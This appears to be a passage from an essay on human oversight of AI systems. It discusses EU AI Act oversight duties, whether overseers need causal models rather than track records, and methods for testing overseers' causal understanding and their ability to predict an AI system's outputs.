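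Gaube and colleagues work through a similar case in hiring. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, one module transcribes the answers, and another rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. The system has a known weakness:

- poor audio → transcription errors → low fit score → no interview

The transcription errors are worse for applicants whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager, trained to judge applicants, gets a warning when a transcript is unreliable and can ignore the score. A technician, trained in technical benchmarks, watches for shifts in the scores of different groups. Compliance officers, trained in fairness, judge whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. The manager could blame each bad transcript on a faulty microphone, while the technician sees one group's scores fall without knowing why. Gaube and colleagues documented the roles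 in this case and found a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility.

The case also shows how a team can overlook the objective. It lists new hires' later job performance as an outcome of the task, but none of the duties in the three layers includes tracking it. Everyone could do their job well without the company finding out whether high scorers make good employees. Even if someone did track it, the company would have no such record for the applicants it turned away.

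### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this knowledge a legal matter. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must supply it in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
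- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Sterz and colleagues match the first and third items to epistemic access, and the last two to causal power and self-control. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden explains in a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

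Organisations still have time to prepare. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Everything on the list concerns the AI system or the overseer's own habits and powers. The list leaves out what else affects the result and how the organisation measures it. Sterz and colleagues point out that it omits even the system's input. The hospital's analyst could know how accurate the scores are, read them correctly, guard against automation bias and have a working stop button, and still report a 16-point benefit from a harmful programme. One could argue that such oversight would still fall short of Article 14, whose stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the list itself contains no warning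 about confounders.

Checking whether an organisation complies is also hard. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two approaches at opposite ends of a range. One is a checklist, which asks, for instance, whether the overseer has received adequate training on the system's limitations. This is cheap, but the auditor may tick every box without learning whether the overseer would catch a mistake. The other is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This gives much better evidence, and Ben Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight, wants evidence like it before deployment. But experiments need specialists, their results may not transfer to another workplace, and nobody has settled how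 often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. But they note that neither approach solves the problem that some requirements have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. They warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend its own in hindsight as the best possible. Gaube and colleagues also criticise vague criteria, and cite legal work by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) on automation bias in the Act.

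Causal knowledge should be easier to test than fairness. Once someone has written down the causal graph, an examiner can mark answers to questions such as "What would happen to readmissions if the system picked only high-risk patients?", though the marking may be wrong if the graph is wrong.

### Is a tested track record enough?

Perhaps overseers don't need a causal model. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine relies on treatments whose workings nobody fully understands, so doctors can reasonably use an opaque AI system if careful tests show that it performs well. On this view, an overseer needs to know the system's track record and can leave the explanation to researchers.

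Plausible explanations often turn out to be wrong. The randomised trial of the Camden programme found that it did almost nothing to keep frequent patients out of hospital, even though there was good reason to expect it would. An overseer who had a convincing causal explanation but no trial would have misjudged the programme.

But it matters a great deal what the record measures. A record of accurate predictions isn't enough, because in the radiotherapy example the model's AUC rose while more patients died. A randomised trial of what happens to patients when doctors use the system is far better. It also provides causal knowledge, since it establishes the effect of using the system on patients' health. An overseer who relies on such a trial therefore has a causal model, though a very small one. The disagreement is about whether she also needs to know the steps by which using the system affects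 patients' health.

When conditions change, an overseer will need to know why a programme works. Suppose the hospital redesigns its follow-up programme, and a trial finds that 20 per cent of enrolled patients return to hospital, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Most of the benefit comes from nurses who spot mistakes in patients' prescriptions during visits. A year later, the hospital's pharmacists start checking every prescription before the patient leaves, so the nurses find few mistakes and most of the benefit disappears. An overseer who knows why the visits helped can predict this loss as soon as the pharmacists start, whereas one who knows only the trial result will keep expecting a 5-point reduction in returns.

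The hospital could still rely on track records if it kept testing the programme, always leaving out a random group of patients. This would work without a theory of why the visits help, but it is slow. Under the usual standards for trials (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm), it takes about 1,100 patients in each group to distinguish a rate of 20 per cent from one of 25 per cent. For rare or very serious failures, waiting for enough data may be unacceptable.

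A hospital's staff, software or mix of patients is always changing, and nobody can run a new trial every time, so someone has to decide which changes matter. The old record can't show which ones do, because it comes from before the change. The overseer needs some idea of what the benefit depends on, which is a causal model, even if a rough one. This seems to me the weak point in the case for track records, since knowing that a system worked under certain conditions is useful only to someone who can recognise those conditions.

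### Knowing what works and knowing why

Biddulph (2025), in *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, draws a related distinction between knowing how to carry out a strategy (procedural understanding) and knowing why it works (causal understanding). Someone can have either without the other. Biddulph takes ibuprofen for pain without knowing how it works, and he knows that tightrope walkers have to keep their centre of gravity above the rope but couldn't do it himself. A chess novice who memorises the Sicilian Defence will probably play better, but needs to know why the opening is effective to adapt it to an unforeseen position.

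According to Biddulph, causal understanding becomes more useful as the range of situations grows. Someone could keep adding rules for taking ibuprofen, such as which pains it doesn't help and which other drugs are similar, but past a certain level of detail, the shortest way to state all the rules is to explain what the molecule does. A commenter on the essay objects that causal understanding can do harm, because a detailed model may be too complicated for a limited mind to use. Biddulph partly agrees, saying that learning more about ibuprofen is probably a waste of effort for ordinary headaches. An overseer whose cases are all alike would probably also waste effort by learning more about their causes.

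An overseer can also understand the AI system's strategy in either way. The hospital's system might pick patients with few earlier admissions, and a nurse who knew this could predict most of its picks. But only someone who also knows why the strategy succeeds, which the influence diagram showed, would expect the picks to change if the hospital retrained the system on a different score. Biddulph notes that some learned strategies may be heuristics that just work, in which case the system contains no causal explanation to find.

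### A theorem about changing conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent can't do well under a wide enough range of changes without a causal model. In their setting, an agent chooses actions to obtain as much expected utility as possible. Its **regret** is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy:

regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

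A shift is an intervention on the agent's surroundings, such as giving every patient a drug. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt prove a theorem that covers almost all decision problems of the type they study. If an agent's regret is low across a large set of shifts, anyone who knows what the agent would do under each shift can work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact when regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. They also prove the reverse, that a good approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

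The intuition in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* is that, to keep the utility high whatever changes, the agent must take account of what directly affects the utility, then of what affects those things, and so on.

An invented example shows how someone's decisions can give away her causal model. A doctor has to label unseen patients "ill" or "well", and scores 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A tester tells her that each patient comes with probability q from a group in which everyone is ill, and otherwise from a group in which everyone has been given a certain drug. If a is the share of people who are ill after taking the drug, the patient is ill with probability q + (1 − q)a. The doctor should say "well" when this is below one half and "ill" when it is above. So the tester raises q until her answer flips, and then solves for a:

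a = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

If she flips at q = 0.375, then a is 0.2. The tester repeats this with a group that has not had the drug, and she flips at q = 1/6, so a is 0.4. Her answers imply that the drug cuts illness from 40 to 20 per cent, although she never said so. If she were slightly off and flipped at 0.35 in the first test, the tester would infer 23 per cent instead of 20. That mistake would lower her accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, so the model can contain a small error even when her regret is small.

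### How far the theorem applies to overseers

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learned or what it is made of, and one of Richens and Everitt's examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. For oversight, the theorem's most useful consequence is that an overseer without an approximately correct causal model will do badly under some change of conditions. The theorem doesn't specify which change, or how likely it is.

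The theorem's main limit is that it assumes low regret under interventions on every variable in the surroundings, and no real overseer faces all of those. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer such shifts has learned less of the causal model. In a ward where nothing important ever changes, the theorem gives an overseer no reason to look beyond the track record, so it does not refute London's argument when conditions are stable.

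Two other limits of the theorem matter less. The agent in the theorem knows what has changed, while overseers often find out late or not at all. That makes the overseer's task harder, so she needs at least as much knowledge as the agent. The original proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions, whereas an overseer who suspends a programme changes what happens to patients. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

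In the theorem, "learned" means only that the information is present in the agent's decisions, as it was in the doctor's labels. A person who has learned the graph in this sense may not be able to draw it or explain it to a colleague. A nurse may choose correctly for years which picks to override, yet give poor reasons when asked. The information could also be spread over a team, since the theorem is about the decisions and not about who makes them. The nurse, the analyst and the compliance officer could satisfy it together if they passed on what they knew.

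A later theorem concerns how far ahead the agent has to plan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals with up to n steps, in surroundings that the agent can fully observe and whose rules don't change. Suppose that an action leads to some result with probability P, and that the agent's success rate is never more than a fraction f below the best possible. Then its decisions reveal P with an error of at most

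√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

With P = 0.5, f = 0.2 and goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 11 percentage points. With one-step goals the formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues prove that no formula can give one for agents that pursue only immediate results. Someone who picks the better of two buttons will press the same one whether the buttons work 90 and 10 per cent of the time or 60 and 50 per cent. A reviewer who approves each output on how it looks now is in much the same position and can do the job well without knowing what the outputs lead to, but an official who has to steer a programme towards a result a year away does need to know.

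The formula also allows large relative errors for rare events. If P is 1 in 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the error can be up to 0.7 percentage points, seven times the true probability. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence, so even a long and excellent record doesn't show that an overseer understands rare failures.

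## Testing what overseers know about the task

Once a hospital has decided what each overseer needs to know about its follow-up programme, it can test her on it. The test covers the task itself, such as why patients return to hospital. An overseer could pass it and still be unable to predict the AI system's output, so that ability needs separate tests.

### Getting someone to draw a causal graph

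The most direct test is to compare a causal graph drawn by the overseer with one that experts have agreed on. It is best for the tester to start with an open question, such as "What affects whether a patient comes back within 30 days?", write each answer on a card, and wait until the overseer has finished before adding cards for the variables she didn't mention. A card that reads "illness at discharge" reveals the confounder, and an overseer who agrees that illness matters when she sees the card may never think of it at work.

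The tester then goes through the cards in pairs and asks, "If someone changed this and nothing else, would that change?" Six cards make 15 pairs. If the answer is yes, the tester asks whether it would still be yes with all the other cards held fixed, because people often draw an arrow straight from the first event in a chain to the last. Asking whether each effect is an increase or a decrease also helps. In the pneumonia records, for example, asthma was linked to a lower risk of death, while the doctors believed it raised the risk.

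The experts' graph may be wrong too. A nurse who knows about a staff shortage might draw a correct arrow that the experts forgot and lose a mark for it. The tester can reduce this risk by having several experts draw the graph separately, not scoring any arrow they disagree on, and asking overseers to explain the arrows that nobody else drew.

### Why two equal scores can mean different things

Suppose that the experts settle on this graph, a version of the earlier one that includes the programme's effects on nurses:

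- illness at discharge → AI system's pick
- illness at discharge → return to hospital
- AI system's pick → nurse visits
- nurse visits → return to hospital
- nurse visits → nurses' workload
- nurses' workload → nurses' sick leave

Two overseers, Ruth and Omar, each draw six arrows and get four right. Both reverse the last arrow because they think sick leave raises the workload of the nurses who remain. Both also add a false arrow from illness at discharge to workload. Ruth omits the true arrow "nurse visits → nurses' workload", and Omar omits the true arrow "illness at discharge → AI system's pick".

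Precision is the share of the drawn arrows that are right, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the person found. Ruth and Omar both score 4/6 on each. Another common score is the structural Hamming distance, which *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) defines as the number of arrows to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other. Both overseers have a distance of 3, with one arrow to add, one to delete and one to reverse.

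The hospital asks them whether the programme reduces readmissions. Ruth knows that illness affects both who is picked for the programme and who is readmitted, so she compares patients of similar risk and finds that the programme adds 2 percentage points. Omar sees no reason to do that, so he compares the two overall rates and reports a 16-point benefit. He gets the answer wrong because he is missing the arrow that makes illness a confounder. Ruth's missing arrow doesn't affect her answer to this question, but if the hospital had asked how the programme affects the nurses, Omar would have been right and Ruth wrong.

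*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) points out that, when the true graph has few arrows, an empty graph can also score better on structural distance than one that contains many of the true arrows. Here, a blank sheet is at distance 6, while a drawing with all six true arrows and seven invented ones is at distance 7, even though the person who drew it knows far more.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed scoring a causal graph by counting the wrong predictions it leads to instead of its wrong arrows. For every ordered pair of variables, X and Y, they check whether the graph would lead to the right prediction for Y if someone set X from outside, assuming that the person predicting adjusts for the direct causes of X shown in the graph. In their example, two graphs each differ from the true graph by one arrow.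 The one with an extra arrow leads to no wrong predictions, while the one with a reversed arrow leads to eight. In a graph of six variables, a single mistake can make up to 10 of the 30 predictions wrong.

They also prove that a drawing gets a perfect score exactly when it contains every true arrow, no matter how many false ones it also contains. An overseer could therefore pass by drawing an arrow from every earlier event to every later one. In theory the extra arrows do no harm, because adjusting for an irrelevant earlier variable doesn't change the answer. In practice each adjustment splits the patients into smaller groups, some of which may be empty.

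On this measure, Ruth makes 9 wrong predictions out of 30 and Omar makes 8, so Omar, who would misjudge the programme, scores slightly better. All of Ruth's errors concern the effects of changing the nurses' workload or their sick leave, which nobody asked about. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) uses data to give each pair a graded distance, so small errors can count for less than large ones. A sum over all pairs would still mix the one prediction the hospital needs with many it doesn't need.

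So the tester should start with the judgement the overseer has to make and identify the arrows it depends on. For the readmissions question, these are the first four on the list. Ruth has all four, but Omar is missing one. Because that omission reverses his conclusion, he should fail rather than just lose a mark.

### Asking for predictions

The tester can also skip the drawing and ask the overseer to predict what an intervention would do. Suppose Ruth and Omar both get the full readmissions table, with its rows for low-risk and high-risk patients, and have to answer two questions:

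1. Of the patients who were enrolled, what share returned?
2. If the hospital enrolled all 1,000 patients, what share would return?

The correct answer is 18 per cent for the first question, which is about seeing, and 27 per cent for the second, which is about doing. Ruth gives two different answers. Omar says 18 per cent both times because he thinks the enrolled patients are a fair sample. Asking both questions shows whether an overseer distinguishes doing from seeing, even if she doesn't know the terminology.

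The tester scores the second answer by the gap between the predicted and the actual share, which is 9 points for Omar. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* notes that measures like this don't require knowing the true graph, because the tester can compare the predictions with data from a real intervention. A hospital planning a randomised trial could ask its overseers for predictions beforehand and mark them when the results come in. Without a trial, the tester has to mark the predictions against the experts' graph.

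An overseer with a wrong belief about cause and effect can still predict outcomes almost correctly. Someone who thinks the programme has no effect would predict that 26 per cent of patients return whether the hospital enrols everyone or no one. The true figures are 27 per cent if it enrols everyone and 25 per cent if it enrols no one, so both predictions are within one percentage point, yet she would let a harmful programme continue. It therefore helps to score the direction of the predicted effect as well as its size, and to ask about several interventions, including some the hospital hasn't tried, such as the pharmacists' prescription checks.

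### Learning to run a sugar factory

Some people can do a job well but can't explain how they do it, so a written test might underrate them. Psychologists have studied this with simulated systems that people learn to control. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments with simulations of this sort. One was a sugar factory, in which the participant decides how many workers to hire each time and tries to keep output at a target. The factory follows a simple rule, which participants don't see:

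output now = 2 × workers now − previous output

The number of workers, in hundreds, and the output, in thousands of tons, both range from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, output also randomly rises or falls by 1,000 tons.

Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants significantly better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved participants' answers, but it improved their control only when they also talked aloud as they worked. Overseers who are trained in a classroom and then given a written exam could therefore get better exam results without doing their work any better.

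Berry and Broadbent also found that the people who controlled the system best tended to answer the questions worst, which some researchers took as evidence for two competing ways of learning, one of them unconscious. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offer a simpler explanation. Participants who soon get the factory to its target stay near it, so they see fewer combinations of output and workforce than those who struggle. The questions cover the whole range of combinations, which gives the participants who struggle an advantage in answering them.

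To test this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students at the University of Bonn run the factory for two blocks of 30 turns, aiming for 9,000 tons. Anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counted as a success. On average, the students hit the target 7.6 times in the first block and about 9 times in the second, an increase too small to be statistically significant. They then answered 12 questions about what the factory would do next and got 5 right, when guessing would have given them 3 at most. Each student saw only about 20 of the 144 combinations in each block. Across two experiments, better controllers had seen fewer combinations, and people who had seen fewer combinations answered fewer questions correctly, as Buchner and colleagues had predicted. They add that this pattern holds only under certain conditions.

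An experienced overseer may be in the same position as the good controller. If she has kept a programme running smoothly for years, she has had little chance to learn what happens when it goes badly wrong, which is when the hospital most needs her.

A participant can even control the factory well while holding a false belief about how it works. Suppose she thinks each worker produces ten tons, regardless of what the factory produced before. To get 9,000 tons, she hires 900 workers. If output is already at 9,000 and chance doesn't interfere, the rule gives 2 × 9 − 9 = 9, and she keeps hitting the target. But if output starts at 6,000, the same 900 workers make it alternate between 12,000 and 6,000 tons, and she never hits the target. A tester who always starts the simulation at the target would never discover her mistake. Starting it at several output levels, or changing the target halfway,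 would expose it.

These students had spent 60 turns on a factory they had never seen before, whereas an overseer may have years of experience. Buchner and colleagues expect that someone with enough practice could work out the rule, and would then do well both at controlling the factory and at answering questions about it. So the experiments show that beginners can be better at one than the other, but not how often this is true of experts.

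### Separating exploration from control

Later psychological research on complex problem solving separates finding out how a system works from steering it. In MicroDYN, a set of short computer tasks, participants get a small unfamiliar system, such as a handball team with three types of training and three qualities that training might affect. They first change the inputs, watch the outputs, and draw an arrow for each effect they find. The screen then shows them the correct arrows, and they have to bring the outputs to target values in a few moves. They get separate scores for the arrows and for control, so those who misunderstood the system can still show that they can steer it once shown the correct arrows.

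The most useful habit in the first phase is to change one input at a time, because a participant who moves two sliders together can't tell which one had the effect.

A hospital could build a similar simulation of its own programme, but the task would involve no confounding, because the participant sets the inputs himself and nothing else can influence them. Omar might do very well by enrolling some patients and not others and seeing that the programme makes things slightly worse, without ever having to consider why the AI system picks the patients it does. To test whether he would consider this, the hospital would have to start by showing him records in which illness had already affected the picks, ask him to judge the programme, and only then let him choose whom to enrol.

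MicroDYN also uses unfamiliar systems to measure how well people learn rather than what they already know. A good score suggests that an overseer would cope with a new programme, but it is weak evidence that she understands the one she works on.

### Misreading what accumulates

An overseer can draw every arrow in a causal diagram correctly and still be wrong about how an effect develops over time. Many quantities that overseers watch are stocks, which build up or run down, such as the number of patients in a programme. Stocks are changed by flows, such as the number of patients who join or leave each week. A stock rises whenever more flows in than out, even if the inflow is falling.

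Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. All the students had taken calculus. Nearly all could tell when the most people entered (96 per cent) and when the most left (95 per cent). But only 44 per cent could tell when the most people were in the store, and 31 per cent when the fewest were.

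Neither answer requires calculation. More people entered the store than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest at minute 13. About 29 per cent instead chose minute 8, when entries exceeded exits by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows.

They then tried to make the task easier in several ways. The table gives the share of participants who correctly said when the stock was largest and when it was smallest.

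| Change to the task | With the change (largest / smallest) | Without it (largest / smallest) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes of data instead of 30 | 52% / 41% | 44% / 31% |
| Numbers in a table or text instead of a graph | 51% / 44% | 61% / 48% |
| A bathtub or two cars instead of a store | 31% / 31% | 22% / 17% |
| Permission to leave early once everything was right | 16% / 13% | 19% / 22% |
| A warm-up exercise in adding up the flows | 27% / 38% | 8% / 16% |

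None of these differences was statistically significant, though the last came close. Some of the groups were small (only 18 people got the store in the bathtub comparison), so the tests could have missed a moderate improvement. In the warm-up exercise, ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave, and participants had to write down how many were inside after each of five minutes. Almost half got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

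In a final experiment, 282 MIT students drew a curve of the number of people in the store. Only 54 per cent drew the right shape, and 71 per cent of the wrong curves copied the shape of a flow.

Not everyone accepts that people fail to understand accumulation. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the way the problem is presented may have hidden what participants really understood. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* found the failure again in 400 participants, but also found several factors that influenced their answers. A tester should therefore present the problem in the form in which overseers meet it at work. For the follow-up programme, she might ask:

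- Forty patients finish the programme each week. Weekly enrolments have fallen from 60 to 55, then 50, then 45. Is the number of patients in the programme going up or down?

It is still going up, by 5 in the latest week. An overseer who says "down" may tell the hospital that the pressure on its nurses is easing when it is getting worse.

Professionals often have help that the students lacked. A hospital's dashboard may show how many patients are in the programme, so nobody has to work it out from the flows. The mistake is more dangerous with stocks that nobody records, such as the number of people who need a check-up and haven't had one.

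### Why asking people whether they understand is not enough

Self-rating, in which overseers score how well they understand the task, is by far the easiest test to run. But people overrate their understanding of causes in particular.

The best-known evidence comes from Rozenblit and Keil (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they had to write out every causal step. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

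Participants rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain the items. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People seem to be able to tell fairly well whether they know a capital city, perhaps because they either recall the name or don't, whereas an explanation can feel complete until they reach the missing step.

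The same may be true of overseers. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For example, someone who asks how a phone connects to a speaker usually wants to know which buttons to press. An overseer who has learned which buttons approve and reject a pick could sincerely answer that she understands how the programme works. Easy access to explanations may lead people to overestimate their understanding even more. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

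Being in charge doesn't seem to make the problem much worse. In three studies with 607 people in total, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, either gave participants a sense of power or measured how powerful they felt. They found the illusion again for devices. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

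An overseer has presumably thought about her own job, while most people have never had to think about how a zipper works. She may therefore rate her own understanding more accurately than a participant rates their understanding of a can opener, but a hospital can't know this without a second test to compare her rating with.

Having overseers write an explanation is a good idea anyway, because the tester can mark it. If Omar writes down every step from the AI system's pick to a patient's return, the tester can see that he left illness out of his account of who gets picked. The drop in his self-rating is less informative. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining one phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated ones. So Omar might become less confident about readmissions after failing to explain how a zipper works,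 without noticing any mistake in his view of readmissions.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a graph | Whether the overseer knows about a confounder | Skill that she can't put into words; how large an effect is and how fast it builds up |
| Predicting the result of an intervention | Whether she distinguishes doing from seeing | Wrong beliefs that give nearly the right number |
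| Controlling a simulated system | Whether she can steer it, including by skill she can't explain | Wrong beliefs that work under the usual conditions; confounding, if she sets all the inputs |
| Rating her own understanding | How confident she is | Most of what she has wrong |

Prediction questions are probably the best place to start for anyone judging a whole programme. They are quick, they resemble the actual judgement, and a real trial can sometimes provide the answers. A drawing is more useful after a wrong prediction, when the tester wants to know which arrow is missing. Simulations take the most work to build, so they make most sense for overseers who have to act quickly and often.

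When two methods disagree, the hospital should consider the overseer's job before deciding that she has failed. A nurse who handles simulated patients well but leaves illness out of her graph may still be good at correcting individual picks, though the hospital shouldn't ask her whether the programme works. An analyst who draws a flawless graph but can't steer the simulation may be able to answer that question, but he shouldn't be in charge of the picks on a busy afternoon.

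## Testing whether overseers can predict the AI system

Predicting what the AI system will do is useful to an overseer in its own right. A nurse who expects the system to pick a certain patient will notice when it doesn't, and may find a fault that way.

The standard tests of whether people can predict an AI system come from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged whether people could understand an AI system by the standard "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments instead.

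### How the two tests work

In **forward simulation**, a participant predicts what the system will output for a new case. A hospital could run the test like this:

1. The nurse studies 20 past patients and sees which of them the system picked. She may also get an explanation of the picks.
2. The tester takes those records away and shows her 20 new patients, without the system's decisions.
3. She has to answer "picked" or "not picked" for every patient.
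4. Her score is the share of her answers that match the system's decisions, whether or not those decisions were good ones.

In **counterfactual simulation**, the nurse sees a patient, the system's decision and usually an explanation. The tester then changes something about the patient, such as her age, and asks what the system would decide now. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, the participant instead says what change would produce a different decision.

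A score means little unless it is compared with what guessing would produce. If the system picks half the patients, an overseer who guesses will be right about 50 per cent of the time. She will also get 15 or more out of 20 about one time in 50, so a tester who examines a large staff should expect a few people to pass by luck.

People can also beat chance without knowing anything about the system. Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who labels every review correctly will match 90 per cent of the program's labels. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by using equal numbers of cases that the system got right and wrong. Because some explanations reveal the output, they also tested people on different cases from the ones that had been explained.

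Hase and Bansal asked 32 trained undergraduates to predict the outputs of two programs, before and after showing them explanations of five kinds. One program labelled film reviews, and the other labelled people as earning more or less than $50,000. Without explanations, the students got 63 per cent right for reviews and 71 per cent for incomes. A list of the most influential features, with their estimated weights, added 11 points for incomes but 1 for reviews. Showing the most similar case the program had learned from added almost 10 points on questions about how the program would respond if a case were changed. The 11-point and almost 10-point gains were the only statistically significant ones in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

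### Accurate explanations are not enough

Perhaps explanations would help more if they described the system more accurately. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a preregistered experiment with 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw a series of jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. Every line contained a peak (for A) or a valley (for B) at a random place, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that had determined the label. Even with a perfect heatmap, participants still had to work out whether the highlighted part was a peak or a valley.

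The researchers made the labels with a rule rather than a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation and could shift the heatmap away from it by an exact amount. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap between heatmap and deciding region | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
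| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell significantly between 100 and 70 per cent overlap, but did not fall further at 55 per cent. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive.

The averages hide a split among the participants who had perfect heatmaps. Of these 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, nobody got more than 15, about what guessing would produce. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a misplaced one is worse than none. But it does show that a hospital can give its overseers a perfectly accurate explanation that many of them can't use.

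### Rules, weights and shortcuts

The form of an explanation matters too. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two ways of describing a whole system. In the study, 340 online participants predicted how an AI would sort wines or mushrooms into two unnamed types. Some got a decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules with thresholds, others got a list of weights to multiply by a case's attributes and add up, and a third group got both. Participants sometimes had the explanation on screen and sometimes worked from memory.

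With the rules on screen, participants correctly predicted 78.7 per cent of the mushroom decisions and 74.8 per cent of the wine decisions. From memory, they predicted 63.9 per cent of each. The weights were easier to remember, and taking them off the screen made no significant difference. Neither form was better overall, but participants did better with weights when predicting wine decisions from memory, and better with rules when predicting mushroom decisions with the explanation on screen. An overseer who won't have the explanation in front of her at work should therefore take the test without it.

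Participants then had to change one attribute of each case so that the AI would give a different answer. This task is harder because it requires finding a change that works rather than choosing between two answers. For wines, participants succeeded in 43.6 per cent of attempts with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules.

To find out why people fail, the researchers built CoXAM, a simulated user with an imperfect memory. It chooses among reasoning strategies by weighing accuracy against effort:

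value of a strategy = chance of being right − cost per second × seconds needed

When CoXAM had both kinds of explanation for the wines, it tended to follow the decision tree, which took about 9 seconds. Judging the attributes by their rough influence instead was slightly more accurate but took 11 seconds. After the researchers fitted CoXAM to each participant, its average accuracy was typically within 2 percentage points of people's on forward simulation and within 6 on the counterfactual task.

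According to CoXAM, people given rules often saved effort on the counterfactual task by repeating a change they had made to an earlier case. CoXAM attributes about 43 per cent of their attempts to this shortcut, which was the least accurate strategy. This figure is inferred from people's choices, but some of the 24 students who thought aloud in an earlier study described taking this shortcut.

The same researchers found another shortcut in *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a study of 335 people. Some participants saw a coloured bar for each attribute, showing how strongly it counted towards one label or the other. The students who thought aloud while using these bars all roughly added them up, which someone can do without knowing anything about how the system treats wine. When the researchers took the bars away, only 32 to 65 per cent of sessions still fitted this strategy. In the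 others, people seemed to rely on a few attributes they thought mattered.

A high score with an explanation on screen may therefore show only that the overseer can read the explanation. But people did learn something from the bars. In *CoAX*, people who had trained with explanations generally predicted better, even after losing them, than a group who never saw any. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), however, the explanations were examples of how an input would have to change for the AI to predict something else. Only those that gave a range of values, rather than a single value, improved understanding significantly compared with a control group.

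### When a language model explains itself

Large language models can explain their answers in prose, which looks much easier to use than a heatmap. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied this question with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an older model, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. They made predictions both without and with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

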